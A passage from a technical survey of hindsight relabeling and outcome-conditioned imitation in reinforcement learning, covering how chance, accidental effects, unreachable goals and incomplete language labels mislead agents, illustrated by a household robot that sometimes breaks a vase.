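Chance causes trouble even when the agent has only one aim. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied imitators that are told to reach a score instead of a place. The best known is Decision Transformer, which learns to predict an action from the total reward the run went on to earn. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high score.

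The simplest test is a single choice among three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average rewards. One of these gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its losses are large enough to bring its average down to −2.5. The recorded agent chose each action a third of the time.

If the user asks for a reward of 1, the gamble gets a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 and the safe action gets 1/3 × 1. The imitator therefore gambles one time in three, and its average reward is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17. It could have earned the requested reward every time by always taking the safe action. More data can't help, because the imitator has already learned the frequencies correctly.

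Paster and colleagues then tried two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20 percent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games came from a strong player and half from one that played only in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. The other game was a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum.

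| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-Learning, which learns values from a fixed collection of runs, solved the gambling task but did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so learning values isn't always the better choice. In the game 2048, the imitator did no better when trained on all five million steps than on 5 percent of them.

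Paster and colleagues' own remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that depend on what the agent did but not on luck. One network assigns the groups, and training penalizes it whenever a group helps a second network predict how the environment will change next. ESPER then labels each run with the average score of its group. In the kitchen, the short trips would form one group and the long trips another. All 80 short trips would get the label "vase intact 50 percent of the time", including the 40 that happened to go well. An agent asked for 100 percent would then take the long route.

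Paster and colleagues prove more generally that an imitator will achieve a commanded goal every time only if knowing that a run achieves the goal gives no extra information about how the world responds to the agent's actions. "In the kitchen" meets this condition, but "in the kitchen, vase intact" does not, because knowing that a short trip left the vase intact reveals that the robot was lucky.

### Separating what the agent controls from what it does not

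*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) builds the same principle into training. It starts with a choice between an action that always earns a reward of 10 and one that has a 1 percent chance of earning 100. An imitator given the command "100" copies the only kind of run that ever earned 100, so it always takes the second action and earns an average of 1.

In their method, the command is a code, z, that a network learns as a summary of the rest of the run. The code may contain information about the agent's later actions but not about its luck. Formally, once the history h, the state s and the action a are known, z must have no mutual information with the next reward r or the next state s′:

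I(r ; z | h, s, a) = 0 and I(s′ ; z | h, s, a) = 0

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another, and it is zero when knowing the first doesn't help. When the agent has to act, the program samples many codes, estimates the average reward from each, and gives the agent the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent will earn the estimated average if the data reflect the world accurately and the networks learn without error.

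An imitator can fail to favor the better action if the recorded agent rarely took it. Yang and colleagues tested this with a choice between two levers, where a parameter p sets both how often each lever gives a reward and how often the recorded agent pulled it. With p = 0.1, the good lever gives a reward 90 percent of the time, but the agent pulled it on only 10 percent of its turns. The bad lever gives a reward 10 percent of the time, and the agent pulled it on the other 90 percent. An imitator conditioned on getting a reward weights each lever by how often it was pulled times how often it gives a reward. The weights are equal, 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, so the imitator picks each lever half the time and gets a reward 50 percent of the time, instead of the 90 percent it would get by always pulling the good lever. In training on 1,000 pulls for several values of p, the imitator always chose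 the two levers equally often, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score.

*Dichotomy of Control* also compares its method with Decision Transformer on *FrozenLake*, a small game in which the agent crosses ice and sometimes slips sideways. When the recorded runs were fairly good, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. When 70 percent of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer did little better than plain copying without a command, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. The main weakness of Dichotomy of Control is that it can't join the good parts of different runs into a better one, as value learning can.

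Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER ignores chance in the rewards themselves and blends two very different behaviours if they have the same average score. They found a counterexample to an early version of ESPER's theory. Paster and colleagues corrected the theory by requiring the agent to take the whole run so far into account.

### Why imitation often works anyway

Relabeled imitation did so well in its early tests despite these problems partly because of its formula. If an action either always or never leads to the goal, P(g | s, a) is 1 or 0, and the imitator never picks an action that fails, however often it took that action before.

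*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to long sequences of actions and repeated rounds. The agent's command includes how many steps it has to reach the goal, so a detour doesn't count as a good example of a quick trip. The paper proves that repeated imitation arrives at the best policy when every action has only one possible result.

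They also prove that if the world is nearly deterministic, as it is for many simulated robots, the agent stays close to the best policy after any fixed number of rounds. For an unlimited number of rounds, they could prove this only in two special cases, or if the agent mixes some random actions into its policy. In some environments where chance plays a larger part, a tiny change in the odds can make the agent's success rate jump. Their proofs assume a finite number of states and unlimited data, so they don't cover the errors of real networks.

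### Copying only the steps that help

Even when chance plays no role, an imitator can copy actions that contributed nothing to the outcome. Zhang and Stadie compared imitation with value learning on five simulated tasks, using relabeled runs for both. They also tried adding imitation to value learning, first by copying every action and then by copying only those that seemed, from the agent's own value estimates, to bring the goal closer. The table shows success rates in percent.

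| Task | Imitation | Value learning | Value learning, copying every action | Value learning, copying helpful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through four rooms | 78 | 86 | 83 | 96 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 50 | 51 | 35 | 58 |
| Pushing a puck | 45 | 55 | 53 | 66 |
| Opening a door | 19 | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| Turning a valve | 17 | 20 | 17 | 28 |

On all five tasks, value learning got worse when the agent imitated every relabeled action and improved when it imitated only selected ones. Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that a relabeled action is certain to be a good choice only for reaching the next state, and may have been a detour on the way to goals further along the run.

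### Bringing back the original command

Selective copying still doesn't use the goal the agent was given. Zhang and colleagues add it by training on each run twice. The first pass uses the goal the agent actually reached and counts the run as a success. The second uses the commanded goal, and the agent learns to expect success only to the extent that the run ended close to that goal. A second network estimates closeness from how few steps separate states in recorded runs, so nobody has to write a distance formula.

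In one experiment, an agent had to move around an obstacle. It got stuck when trained with only relabeled goals and improved slowly with only commanded goals. Training with both worked best, and the commanded goals mattered more as training went on.

In another test, they gave the agent a bad habit by briefly training it to move right before the real training. The plain imitator never lost the habit, because relabeling turned every run to the right into a successful example of reaching a goal on the right. Their method recovered almost completely. Hindsight Experience Replay with a standard value-learning algorithm also failed, even though it keeps the original commands. Nearly all of its runs failed under those commands, so the agent had little information about what to do instead.

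Zhang and colleagues then changed the goals partway through training. The agent had to reach places in one room for 20,000 runs, then places in the diagonally opposite room. Every method got worse at the switch. The new method returned to its earlier accuracy, while the plain imitator was the least accurate throughout. Many of the imitator's runs still ended in the old room, and relabeling turned them into more examples of successfully going there.

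The method has been shown to work mainly on small simulated tasks, and randomness still weakens it. In a navigation task, the agent barely improved with training when 7.5 percent of its actions were replaced with random ones.

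## Can relabeling be limited to effects the agent caused?

Relabeling can be limited approximately to effects the agent caused. A program can test whether the agent affected the object named in the goal, and relabel only the runs in which it did. In simulated robot tasks, such a filter helps agents learn from fewer attempts. But it doesn't distinguish accidental effects from intended ones, because a robot that knocks over a vase by accident has still caused it to break.

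### Success by doing nothing

Relabeling counts a run as a success even when a robot arm never touches the block it was told to push. An agent that kept a separate estimate for every state and goal would learn nothing false from this, because leaving a block alone does keep it where it is. But a neural network generalizes between goals, and the block is almost never already at the commanded target. Chuck and colleagues point out that the arm should keep away from the block if it is already at the target, but has to touch it otherwise. An untrained arm rarely touches the block, so most of its relabeled runs are examples of keeping away.

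*Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) had described the same failure using a footballer who misses the ball at a penalty kick. Relabeling treats the kick as a successful way to put the ball on the penalty spot. Manela and Biess's remedy is to check whether the new goal was already met before storing a relabeled step, and to discard the step if it was. They tested this on three simulated tasks in which a hand or a robot arm had to pick up a ball and throw it at a target. Plain Hindsight Experience Replay almost never succeeded, and the check raised the success rate on all three tasks. In most cases, the agents trained without the check also estimated higher rewards than those trained with it, although they performed worse.

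Manela and Biess's check is not enough when objects move by themselves. In a simulated air hockey game that Chuck and colleagues used, gravity pulls the puck towards the agent's end of the table, and the run ends when the puck gets there. If the paddle misses, relabeling makes that end the goal and rewards the miss. The check would keep nearly the whole run because the puck was somewhere else until the last moment. A rule that kept only runs in which the puck moved would also keep this one. To reject the run, the program has to determine that the puck would have ended up at the agent's end anyway.

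### Imagining the object away

Chuck and colleagues say that one object interacts with another if the second would have behaved differently had the first been absent. They call the imagined situation a null counterfactual. In symbols, object i interacts with object j during a step if

P(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ P(s′ⱼ | s without i)

Here s is the state of everything at the start of the step, and s′ⱼ is the state of object j at the end. Two balls interact if they collide, because removing one would change the other's path, but not if they pass without touching. The definition also covers influence without movement, such as an arm holding a ball still on a slope, because the ball would roll away without the arm.

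Nobody can replay a recorded step with the arm missing, so the method estimates the answer with learned models:

1. A network learns to predict each object's next state from the current state and the action. One of its inputs is a mask that marks some objects as absent.
2. For each recorded step, the program compares how probable the actual result was with a given object present and with it masked. It counts an interaction if the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold.
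3. A second network learns to predict the outcome of these comparisons. It covers all pairs of objects at once, so the program no longer has to run a separate comparison for each pair.
4. The two networks train in turns, and the first uses the second's answers as its masks. Without this step, the first network might give a result a low probability only because it had rarely seen a scene with that object missing, and the program would mistake this for an interaction.

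Suppose the network gives the block's new position a probability of 60 percent with the arm present and 1 percent with it masked. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 4.1, which is above the threshold of 1 that Chuck and colleagues used. If the arm only hovered nearby, the probabilities might be 90 and 88 percent, and their logarithms would differ by 0.02.

The first network learns best from runs in which some objects really are missing, but the robot simulations had no such runs. Chuck and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict an object's next state from its current state alone. When a puck keeps falling just as this network predicts, probably nothing else is affecting it. The program can then mark other objects as absent without making the record false. Interactions were also rare, occurring in some tasks only once in 10,000 steps, so the researchers raised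 the share of surprising steps to about 20 percent of the training sample.

### Following the chain from action to object

The program then links interactions over time into chains. In air hockey, the agent's action moves the paddle and the paddle hits the puck, which makes a chain from the action to the puck. Once a chain has reached an object, the object counts as affected for the rest of the run. If the paddle first hits the puck at step 40, the program can use only the puck's later positions as achieved goals. If no chain reaches the puck, the program doesn't relabel the run and keeps only the original copy, scored against the commanded goal.

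One false detection can create a chain that never existed, for example by linking the paddle to an obstacle that bumped the puck. In the tasks with obstacles, Chuck and colleagues therefore accepted only direct interactions between what the agent controls and the target object. This rule is more reliable but too strict, since an agent that knocks one block into another gets no credit for moving the second. They also required a minimum number of interactions per run, because a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how much the agent affected the object.

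### How well the filter works

Chuck and colleagues checked the test's answers against the simulator's record of which objects touched. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on samples in which half the cases were real interactions, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

| Task | Null counterfactual test | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5 | 13.7 |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4 | 16.0 |
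| Air hockey | 11.3 | 14.3 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 |

They then trained agents on these kinds of tasks, some with smaller objects or added obstacles. They compared the filter with plain relabeling, with learning without relabeling, and with methods that encourage the agent to seek out interactions. Agents with the filter needed no more practice than agents trained in the other ways, and in the best case about a quarter as much, although each result rests on only five training runs. The learned test worked as well as the simulator's true record of contacts and sometimes better. Chuck and colleagues suggest that the learned test may help by ignoring touches that barely move the object.

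The filter reduced the practice agents needed, but the extra computing made training with the learned test take between 1.4 and 2.7 times as long as with plain relabeling. In air hockey, no agent learned anything from a rare yes-or-no reward, with or without the filter, so the researchers used a reward that rises as the puck gets closer to the target. The filter helped with that reward. The researchers expect it to be of little use for tasks such as walking, and say that interactions may even be harmful in driving, where touching another object usually means a crash.

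### False beliefs about what can be reached

The filter removes misleading successes, but the agent reached every goal that remains, so an agent trained only on these goals never sees an example of one it can't reach. Schramm and colleagues described how failures are left out of the training data when outcomes depend on luck, but examples of unreachable goals are missing even when nothing is random.

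Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) examined how such agents plan in *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*. In the agents they studied, one network generates intermediate targets and another estimates how easily the agent could reach each one. If the second network has never trained on an unreachable target, it may rate one as a convenient shortcut. They call these errors delusions, after the psychiatric term for false beliefs that a person can't reject.

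Their main test is a game on a grid with deadly lava, in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. It can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, every state in which it lacks the sword is out of reach. Other targets are impossible from the start, such as a square surrounded by lava. Whether the agent learns to recognize these targets depends on where the relabeled goals come from:

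| Source of the relabeled goal | What the agent can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later moment of the same run | How far away reachable states are | Includes no unreachable targets |
| Any moment of the same run | That some earlier states are now out of reach | Leaves out distant states and states seen only in other runs |
| Any run of the same task | Which known states are out of reach, and longer distances | Teaches little about nearby targets and includes no impossible ones |
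| The agent's own proposals | Which proposed targets are impossible | Needs extra computation |

In the kitchen example, suppose the robot breaks the vase halfway through a trip. If achieved goals come only from later moments, every goal attached to the rest of the trip includes a broken vase. A planner trained only on such records could not learn from them that a broken vase can't be made intact again, so it might plan to break the vase and have it whole later. If goals can also come from earlier moments, some records pair the broken vase with the goal of an intact one, and the planner can learn that this goal is impossible.

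Zhao and colleagues' learning rule makes this possible. It estimates the distance to a target as one more than its estimate from the next state, so the estimate keeps rising if the agent can never reach the target. The rule can only correct estimates for targets that appear in the training data or are similar enough for the network to generalize to them.

Their standard mixture takes half of the relabeled goals from the same run, a quarter from other runs of the task and a quarter from the agent's own proposals. They tested it on Skipper, a planning agent that practised on 50 versions of the game and then played new ones. About 3 percent of the targets it proposed were impossible and about 5 percent were temporarily out of reach. When the researchers added a network trained on the mixture to judge the targets, Skipper misjudged both kinds less, chose them less often and did better in the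 new games.

The best mixture depended on the task and the planner. Using more of the agent's own proposals reduced mistakes about impossible targets, while using more goals from other runs reduced mistakes about states that were out of reach. In the sword game, Skipper did best with goals from its own and other runs, but the planner LEAP did best with goals from its own runs and its own proposals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) argues that networks will always propose some impossible targets, so training agents to reject them is better than trying to prevent them.

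### Causing the breakage and aiming at it

The causal filter doesn't reveal what an agent was trying to do, and neither do better beliefs about what is possible. On the 40 trips that broke the vase, the robot's actions made it hit the vase, which would otherwise have stayed whole. If the goal concerns the vase, all 40 trips pass the filter, and relabeling counts them as successes at breaking it. If the goal map records only the robot's location, the filter doesn't check the vase, and all 100 trips pass because the robot's actions determined where it went.

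Applying the filter to the vase could even make the data worse. On the other 60 trips, the robot never touched the vase, which would have been intact without the robot too, so the filter would drop those trips and keep only the 40 breakages. The relabeled records would then contain no examples of how to spare a vase, although trips made under a command to protect it would remain in their original form. The filter is meant to remove runs in which the agent left an object alone. Leaving the object alone is a failure if the robot was told to push a block, but it is what the owner wants if the object is a vase.

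Chuck and colleagues write that the filter should keep runs in which the agent's behaviour is "responsible" for the outcome, but it tests only causal responsibility. If a robot breaks a vase on two trips that are identical at every step, but was told to "go to the kitchen" on one and "break the vase" on the other, the filter must give the same result for both, because it uses the states, the actions and the model's predictions but not the command. A program could distinguish these two trips by checking the command. But a robot told to go to the kitchen might also break the vase on purpose to clear its path, and distinguishing that from an accident requires a definition of intention as well as one of causation.

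## Do agents trained on relabeled instructions follow instructions better?

Agents trained on relabeled instructions completed more of their assigned tasks in three systems published in 2026. The gains shrank or vanished when the new instructions were a poor match for what the agents had done. But the tests mostly measure task completion, and an agent can sometimes complete a task without using its instruction.

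### One run, many true descriptions

When goals are numbers, a designer chooses the goal map once and the program applies it to every run, but a labeler who describes goals in sentences has to decide which facts to mention for each run. Suppose the owner of the household robot tells it to go to the laundry, but it takes the short route to the kitchen and breaks the vase. "Go to the kitchen", "take the short route to the kitchen", "break the vase" and "go to the kitchen and break the vase" are all true of this trip. The label chosen determines which future command will lead the robot to repeat the trip.

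In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) built an early labeler for an agent that fetches objects in a grid world. They trained the labeler on the instructions and final states of the agent's successful runs. Only 78 percent of its labels were right by the end, yet the agent did nearly as well as one with perfect labels.

Newer systems use large language models as labelers, and their designers disagree about whether the labeler should know the original command. The labeler in *ProgramDistill* (2026), which turns recorded use of web apps into programming tasks, is "deliberately NOT told what the agent originally intended" and writes one sentence about what the evidence proves the agent accomplished. In *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), the labeler sees the command and looks for a smaller task within it that the agent completed. Showing the command keeps the new instructions close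 to what users ask for, but it also makes the labeler more likely to assume that an ambiguous run achieved the intended result.

### Household chores in a text game

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, introduced Hindsight Supervised Learning, a form of relabeled imitation for language-model agents. Their main test is ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to microwave 1". In one example, the agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it puts a mug in the fridge instead. The method turns this run into a demonstration of putting a mug in the fridge:

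1. At each training step, the agent attempts 18 tasks.
2. A larger language model goes through each run, keeping track of where the agent is and what it is holding. It lists every goal the agent achieved, as long as the goal fits one of six templates, such as "put a clean [object] in [receptacle]".
3. For each achieved goal, the program cuts the run off at the step where the agent achieved it. The larger model then marks every action up to that point as relevant or irrelevant to the goal.
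4. The program stores the results in a queue of 100 recent demonstrations. The agent trains on these together with correct demonstrations from the original dataset.

Unlike most earlier methods, this one also relabels successful runs, because an agent often achieves other goals on the way to the commanded one. The agent was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and the labeler was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. The table shows success rates in percent.

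| Method | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model does the chores itself | 33.6 | 20.9 |
| Small agent, correct demonstrations only | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| Same, plus the agent's own successful runs | 84.3 | 76.9 |
| Same, plus demonstrations by the larger model | 83.6 | 88.8 |
| Same, plus relabeled runs | 93.6 | 97.8 |

When Li and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the average in new rooms rose from 75.9 to 96.3 percent, so the result wasn't a lucky run. The larger model was much better at describing finished runs than at doing the chores, and it completed only a fifth of the tasks itself, so the small agent didn't simply copy its skill at chores.

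The gains were smaller on two other tests. Success at crafting items in a simplified version of Minecraft rose from 70.0 to 75.1 percent, and the score on a simulated shopping site rose from 63.8 to 67.0. Li and colleagues expected smaller gains here because each test has only one type of task. On the shopping site, a run ends with a single purchase, so it can achieve only one goal.

### Leaving out the useless actions

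Hindsight Supervised Learning keeps the agent from copying detours by removing irrelevant actions from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a run of T steps with the new instruction I′, the loss is

L = (1/T) Σₜ −zₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ, I′)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is everything the agent had done and observed by then. The mask zₜ is 1 if the labeler marked the action as relevant and 0 otherwise. Raising the probability of a relevant action reduces the loss, but the probability of an irrelevant action has no effect on it. Suppose the robot stops to check a window on its way to the kitchen. With the mask, the robot doesn't learn to check the window, but it still learns how to continue afterwards because the detour stays in the history.

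The labeler for the Minecraft test treats mistakes in a similar way. If the agent puts a wrong item in the crafting grid and later takes it out, the labeler marks the removal as necessary but not the placement, so the agent can learn to correct the mistake without learning to make it.

Li and colleagues also make a demonstration more likely to appear in training if it shows the agent solving a long task with few irrelevant actions. A demonstration with T actions, n of them relevant, gets the weight (n/T)^0.8 × n. Five relevant actions out of five give a weight of 5, five out of ten give about 2.9, and two out of two give 2. The next table shows how the agent performed in new rooms when the researchers removed parts of the method.

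| Version | 800 correct demonstrations | All (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 55.2 | 78.4 |
| Full method | 83.6 | 97.8 |
| Without the mask | 58.2 | 90.3 |
| Without the weights | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Relabeling only the final goals of failed runs | 67.9 | 70.2 |

With 800 demonstrations, the full method gained 28.4 points. Without the mask, the gain fell to 3 points, and in familiar rooms it disappeared entirely. The mask mattered less with the full dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that a weaker agent wanders more, for example by repeatedly visiting the same cupboard, so more of what it does isn't worth copying. Zhang and Stadie's agents had also done better when they copied only selected actions.

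The version in the last row is closest to older relabeling methods. With the full dataset, it did worse than ordinary training without relabeling. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent fails less often, leaving fewer failures to relabel. That explains why more demonstrations hardly helped this version, but not why it did worse than ordinary training.

They also prove an upper limit on how far the agent's choices can differ from an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. One term in the limit is 2(T − 1)δ, where T is the maximum number of steps and δ is the average difference between the relabeled demonstrations and the expert. The mask is meant to reduce δ. But ALFWorld allows 40 steps, so the term is 78δ. If δ is above about 0.013, the limit exceeds 1 and doesn't constrain the difference at all. The argument for the mask therefore depends on the experiments.

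Li and colleagues checked 200 relabeled demonstrations by hand and found 180 correct. In one of the wrong ones, the labeler wrote "put a cool tomato in fridge", but the agent had used the fridge to cool the tomato and never left it there.

Relabeling also gives an agent the most practice at what it already tends to do. The agent often put an object somewhere by accident but rarely examined one under a lamp, so examining made up less than 5 percent of the relabeled data. An agent trained with 800 correct demonstrations always succeeded at simple placing tasks but completed only 55 percent of the examining tasks.

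### Two models check each instruction

*AgentHER* lets its labeler write new instructions freely instead of filling in templates. Its main test is WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, attempted 612 of the tasks and produced 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones for training. The trained models then attempted 200 other tasks. The relabeling has four stages:

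1. The program sorts failures by type and discards runs that produced nothing useful or contain serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. A language model lists the facts that the agent established.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction that would make the run a perfect success. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks every claim in the instruction against the run. If either model's confidence is too low, GPT-4o-mini can try again, up to three times in all.
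4. The program turns accepted runs into examples to imitate and into preference pairs, which contrast the new instruction with the original one.

The third-stage check can be bypassed. If no attempt passes both models, the published algorithm can accept an instruction that the second model never evaluated, as long as GPT-4o-mini's confidence was at least 80 percent of the usual threshold.

The pipeline accepted 2,144 of the 3,000 failures, for about three dollars in total. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded on 8.2 percent of the held-out tasks before training, 17.8 percent after training on the successful runs alone, and 26.5 percent with the relabeled failures added. GPT-4o improved from 22.3 to 29.9 percent with the same addition. Relabeled web runs also raised Qwen2.5's score on ToolBench, a test of calling software tools, from 57.1 to 66.6 percent.

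Human raters judged how many of the instructions accepted by different versions of the pipeline were invalid. The table compares these error rates with the success rates of the seven-billion-parameter model, both in percent.

| Version | Invalid instructions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 2.9 | 26.5 |
| One model instead of two | 5.9 | 25.7 |
| No weighting by severity of errors | 4.3 | 25.0 |
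| No sorting of failures | 7.5 | 23.8 |
| No confidence threshold | 15.0 | 22.3 |
| Random instructions | not rated | 20.4 |
| No relabeled runs | none | 17.8 |

Success generally fell as the share of invalid instructions rose, though each version also changed which runs the model trained on. Random instructions lowered the model's success rate by 6.1 points, but it still did 2.6 points better than with no relabeled runs, so some of the gain didn't depend on matching each run to the right instruction. The model may have learned general browsing skills from the extra runs, such as how to open a page or apply a filter. But those skills can't explain the whole gain, because a model trained on the same 3,000 failures under their original instructions reached only 13.9 percent.

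### Robots that get credit for what they touched

Xu and colleagues' method, Learning from Hindsight, relabels videos of robot arms to train models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. A labeler asked to describe a video will usually produce some instruction even if the arm moved only by accident, so Xu and colleagues make it first check whether the gripper touched anything. It must look for fingers closing around an object, an object that moved or tilted, or a shadow that changed. If it finds none of these, it must answer "Nothing", and the program discards the label. Otherwise it writes one command of under 20 words, using a list of the objects in the scene.

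The contact check resembles Chuck and colleagues' causal filter, but it relies on a model's visual judgment instead of a prediction of what would have happened without the arm.

The robot then learns by comparing several attempts at the same instruction. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, their rewards don't differ, so the robot has nothing to learn from. Suppose one of them put the tape in the bowl. The labeler proposes that as a new instruction, and a second query gives each of the eight attempts a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 if the video is unclear. If two of the eight succeeded at the new instruction, each success gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

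Scoring the whole group also means that the data includes attempts that fail at the new instruction. The labeler based the instruction on only one attempt, so the other seven can show that the same behaviour doesn't always work, whereas relabeled imitation has no such counterexamples.

The physical arm succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabeling and 22 percent without it, but this was on a single task, and the researchers trained each version only once. The simulated results are firmer because they cover four sets of ten tasks, with four training runs per set. In simulation, robots trained with relabeling needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the final performance of those trained without it.

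Further tests show that the new instructions had to match the robot's behaviour. In one simulated task, the robot never managed to close a microwave without relabeling, but its success rate reached 94 percent with it. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups of runs and left everything else unchanged, the success rate fell to zero. Random rewards, rephrased commands and new rewards for the original command all helped much less than full relabeling.

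The microwave task also provides direct evidence on whether a relabeled outcome displaces the original command. Early on, some attempts to close the microwave involved a mug, and the labeler gave them instructions such as "put the mug inside the microwave". As the robot learned the task, it stopped going for the mug when told to "close the microwave", whereas an agent that took the outcome for the meaning of the command would have continued. The robot also kept training on the real command, and this training penalized going for the mug once some attempts had succeeded.

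The learning method also mattered. Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier method that imitates relabeled runs. After 20 training steps, its success rate was 1.5 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for training without relabeling and 29.1 percent for Learning from Hindsight.

The robots also improved less when the researchers removed the labeler's list of objects, its option to answer "Nothing" or its option to be unsure. Relabeling only groups with an average reward below 0.8 worked better than relabeling every group. Even with these restrictions, the labeler made mistakes. In one run, the robot had to put a wine bottle in a bowl, but the labeler wrote that it should pour the bottle's contents into the bowl.

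### A true label can leave things out

All three systems check whether the run supports the label, but not whether the label covers everything important in the run. If C(g) is the set of claims in label g and F(τ) is the set of facts about run τ, a true label satisfies

C(g) ⊆ F(τ)

A complete label would also have to mention every fact in F(τ) that matters to the user. On the trips that broke the vase, "go to the kitchen" is true, so a strict judge would accept it, but it is incomplete because it omits the broken vase.

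The human ratings have the same limit. In *AgentHER*, raters judged 137 sampled instructions and accepted 97.1 percent of them as having a run that was a "correct and complete demonstration" of the instruction. A run counted as complete if it did everything the instruction asked for, even if it also did things the instruction didn't mention. The raters didn't see the original command either, so they couldn't notice if the new instruction had dropped one of the original's conditions.

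Hindsight Supervised Learning comes closer to complete labels because its labeler lists every goal achieved in a run. But the list includes only goals that fit the six templates, and each goal becomes a separate demonstration whose label omits the others. The labeler can partly make up for this by masking steps that are irrelevant to a demonstration's goal. If the agent moved a mug before cleaning a cloth, the labeler can mask the steps with the mug in the cloth demonstration. But it can't mask an unwanted effect of a necessary step, such as a vase falling as the robot walks past.

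No label can mention every fact about a run, and a long list would make a poor instruction, just as the entire state made a poor goal for the agents of Vélez García and colleagues. The difficulty is choosing which facts to include. An owner who says "go to the kitchen" usually also expects the robot to leave the vase intact, though the instruction doesn't mention it. If a labeler writes the same words for a trip that broke the vase, they don't imply that expectation, but the robot can't tell the two instructions apart.

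An agent can also learn to base the unlabeled part of a behaviour on its surroundings. *Sight* (2026) points out that if an instruction doesn't say which arm or object to use, a robot that imitates demonstrations may learn to choose based on the scene. The paper addresses this by stating the choice in the training instruction.

The method in *HATS* (2026) for training agents that operate apps includes a check for steps missing from the proposed instruction. An agent carries out the instruction, and a language model compares the agent's steps with those of the original run. If the agent skipped something, the model adds it to the instruction. If a robot had gone out of its way to push the vase over, this check would probably add the pushing to the label, which would at least keep the robot from learning it as part of "go to the kitchen". But the check compares steps, so it would miss a vase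 that broke by chance on an otherwise identical trip.

Even a complete goal may not be worth learning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests treat all goals as equally valuable and safe, whereas a real agent's accidental goals may be useless or even malicious. They suggest comparing each goal with the user's instructions and filtering out the harmful ones.

### What the success scores leave out

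A run in ALFWorld succeeds if it meets all the conditions of its goal, even if the agent moved other things along the way. Similarly, the robot succeeds if the green container ends up in the bowl. These scores show that relabeling helps agents do what the instruction mentions, but they don't measure damage outside the task. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes training agents to operate computers, notes that successful runs can contain unintended changes, so its graders record side effects separately from whether the agent fulfilled the request.

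High scores don't always show that an agent used its instruction, either. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot models in scenes that training had always paired with the same target object. In simulation, all four succeeded at least 98 percent of the time with the original instructions. When asked for a different object within reach in the same scene, π0.5, which Xu and colleagues also used in most of their experiments, went for the original object in 86.5 percent of trials and the requested one in 13 percent. The other three models went for the original object even more often.

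Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a robot needs its instruction by how uncertain the task remains once the scene is known:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of demonstrations in scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, that scene adds nothing to H, and the robot can ignore the instruction there. With 16 equally common tasks in every scene, H is 4 bits. Guo and colleagues calculate 0.88 bits for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, which is less than the 1 bit of uncertainty between two equally likely tasks. Their own test has 3.78 bits. It also scores choosing the right action separately from carrying it out, and reserves 20 percent of the score for stopping once the task is done.

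π0.5 scored 100 percent for choosing correctly on familiar tasks that required picking objects by properties such as color and size, but 32 percent when the instructions combined familiar words in new ways.

Relabeling might help with this problem, because it attaches several different instructions to runs in the same scene. For example, the microwave robot trained on instructions about the mug and the door as well as the command to close the microwave. Xu and colleagues' main simulated tests also change the task in familiar scenes, so a robot that repeats its old habit will fail. But the robot practises the new tasks during training and could form new habits. A stricter test would train robots with and without relabeling, then swap the instructions in a fixed scene.

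In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a related remedy. For each recorded scene, they generated instructions and actions for things the robot could have done but didn't. Navigation robots trained with these additions followed instructions successfully twice as often as robots trained on the original data. Relabeling with achieved goals, by contrast, can add instructions only for what some robot has already done.

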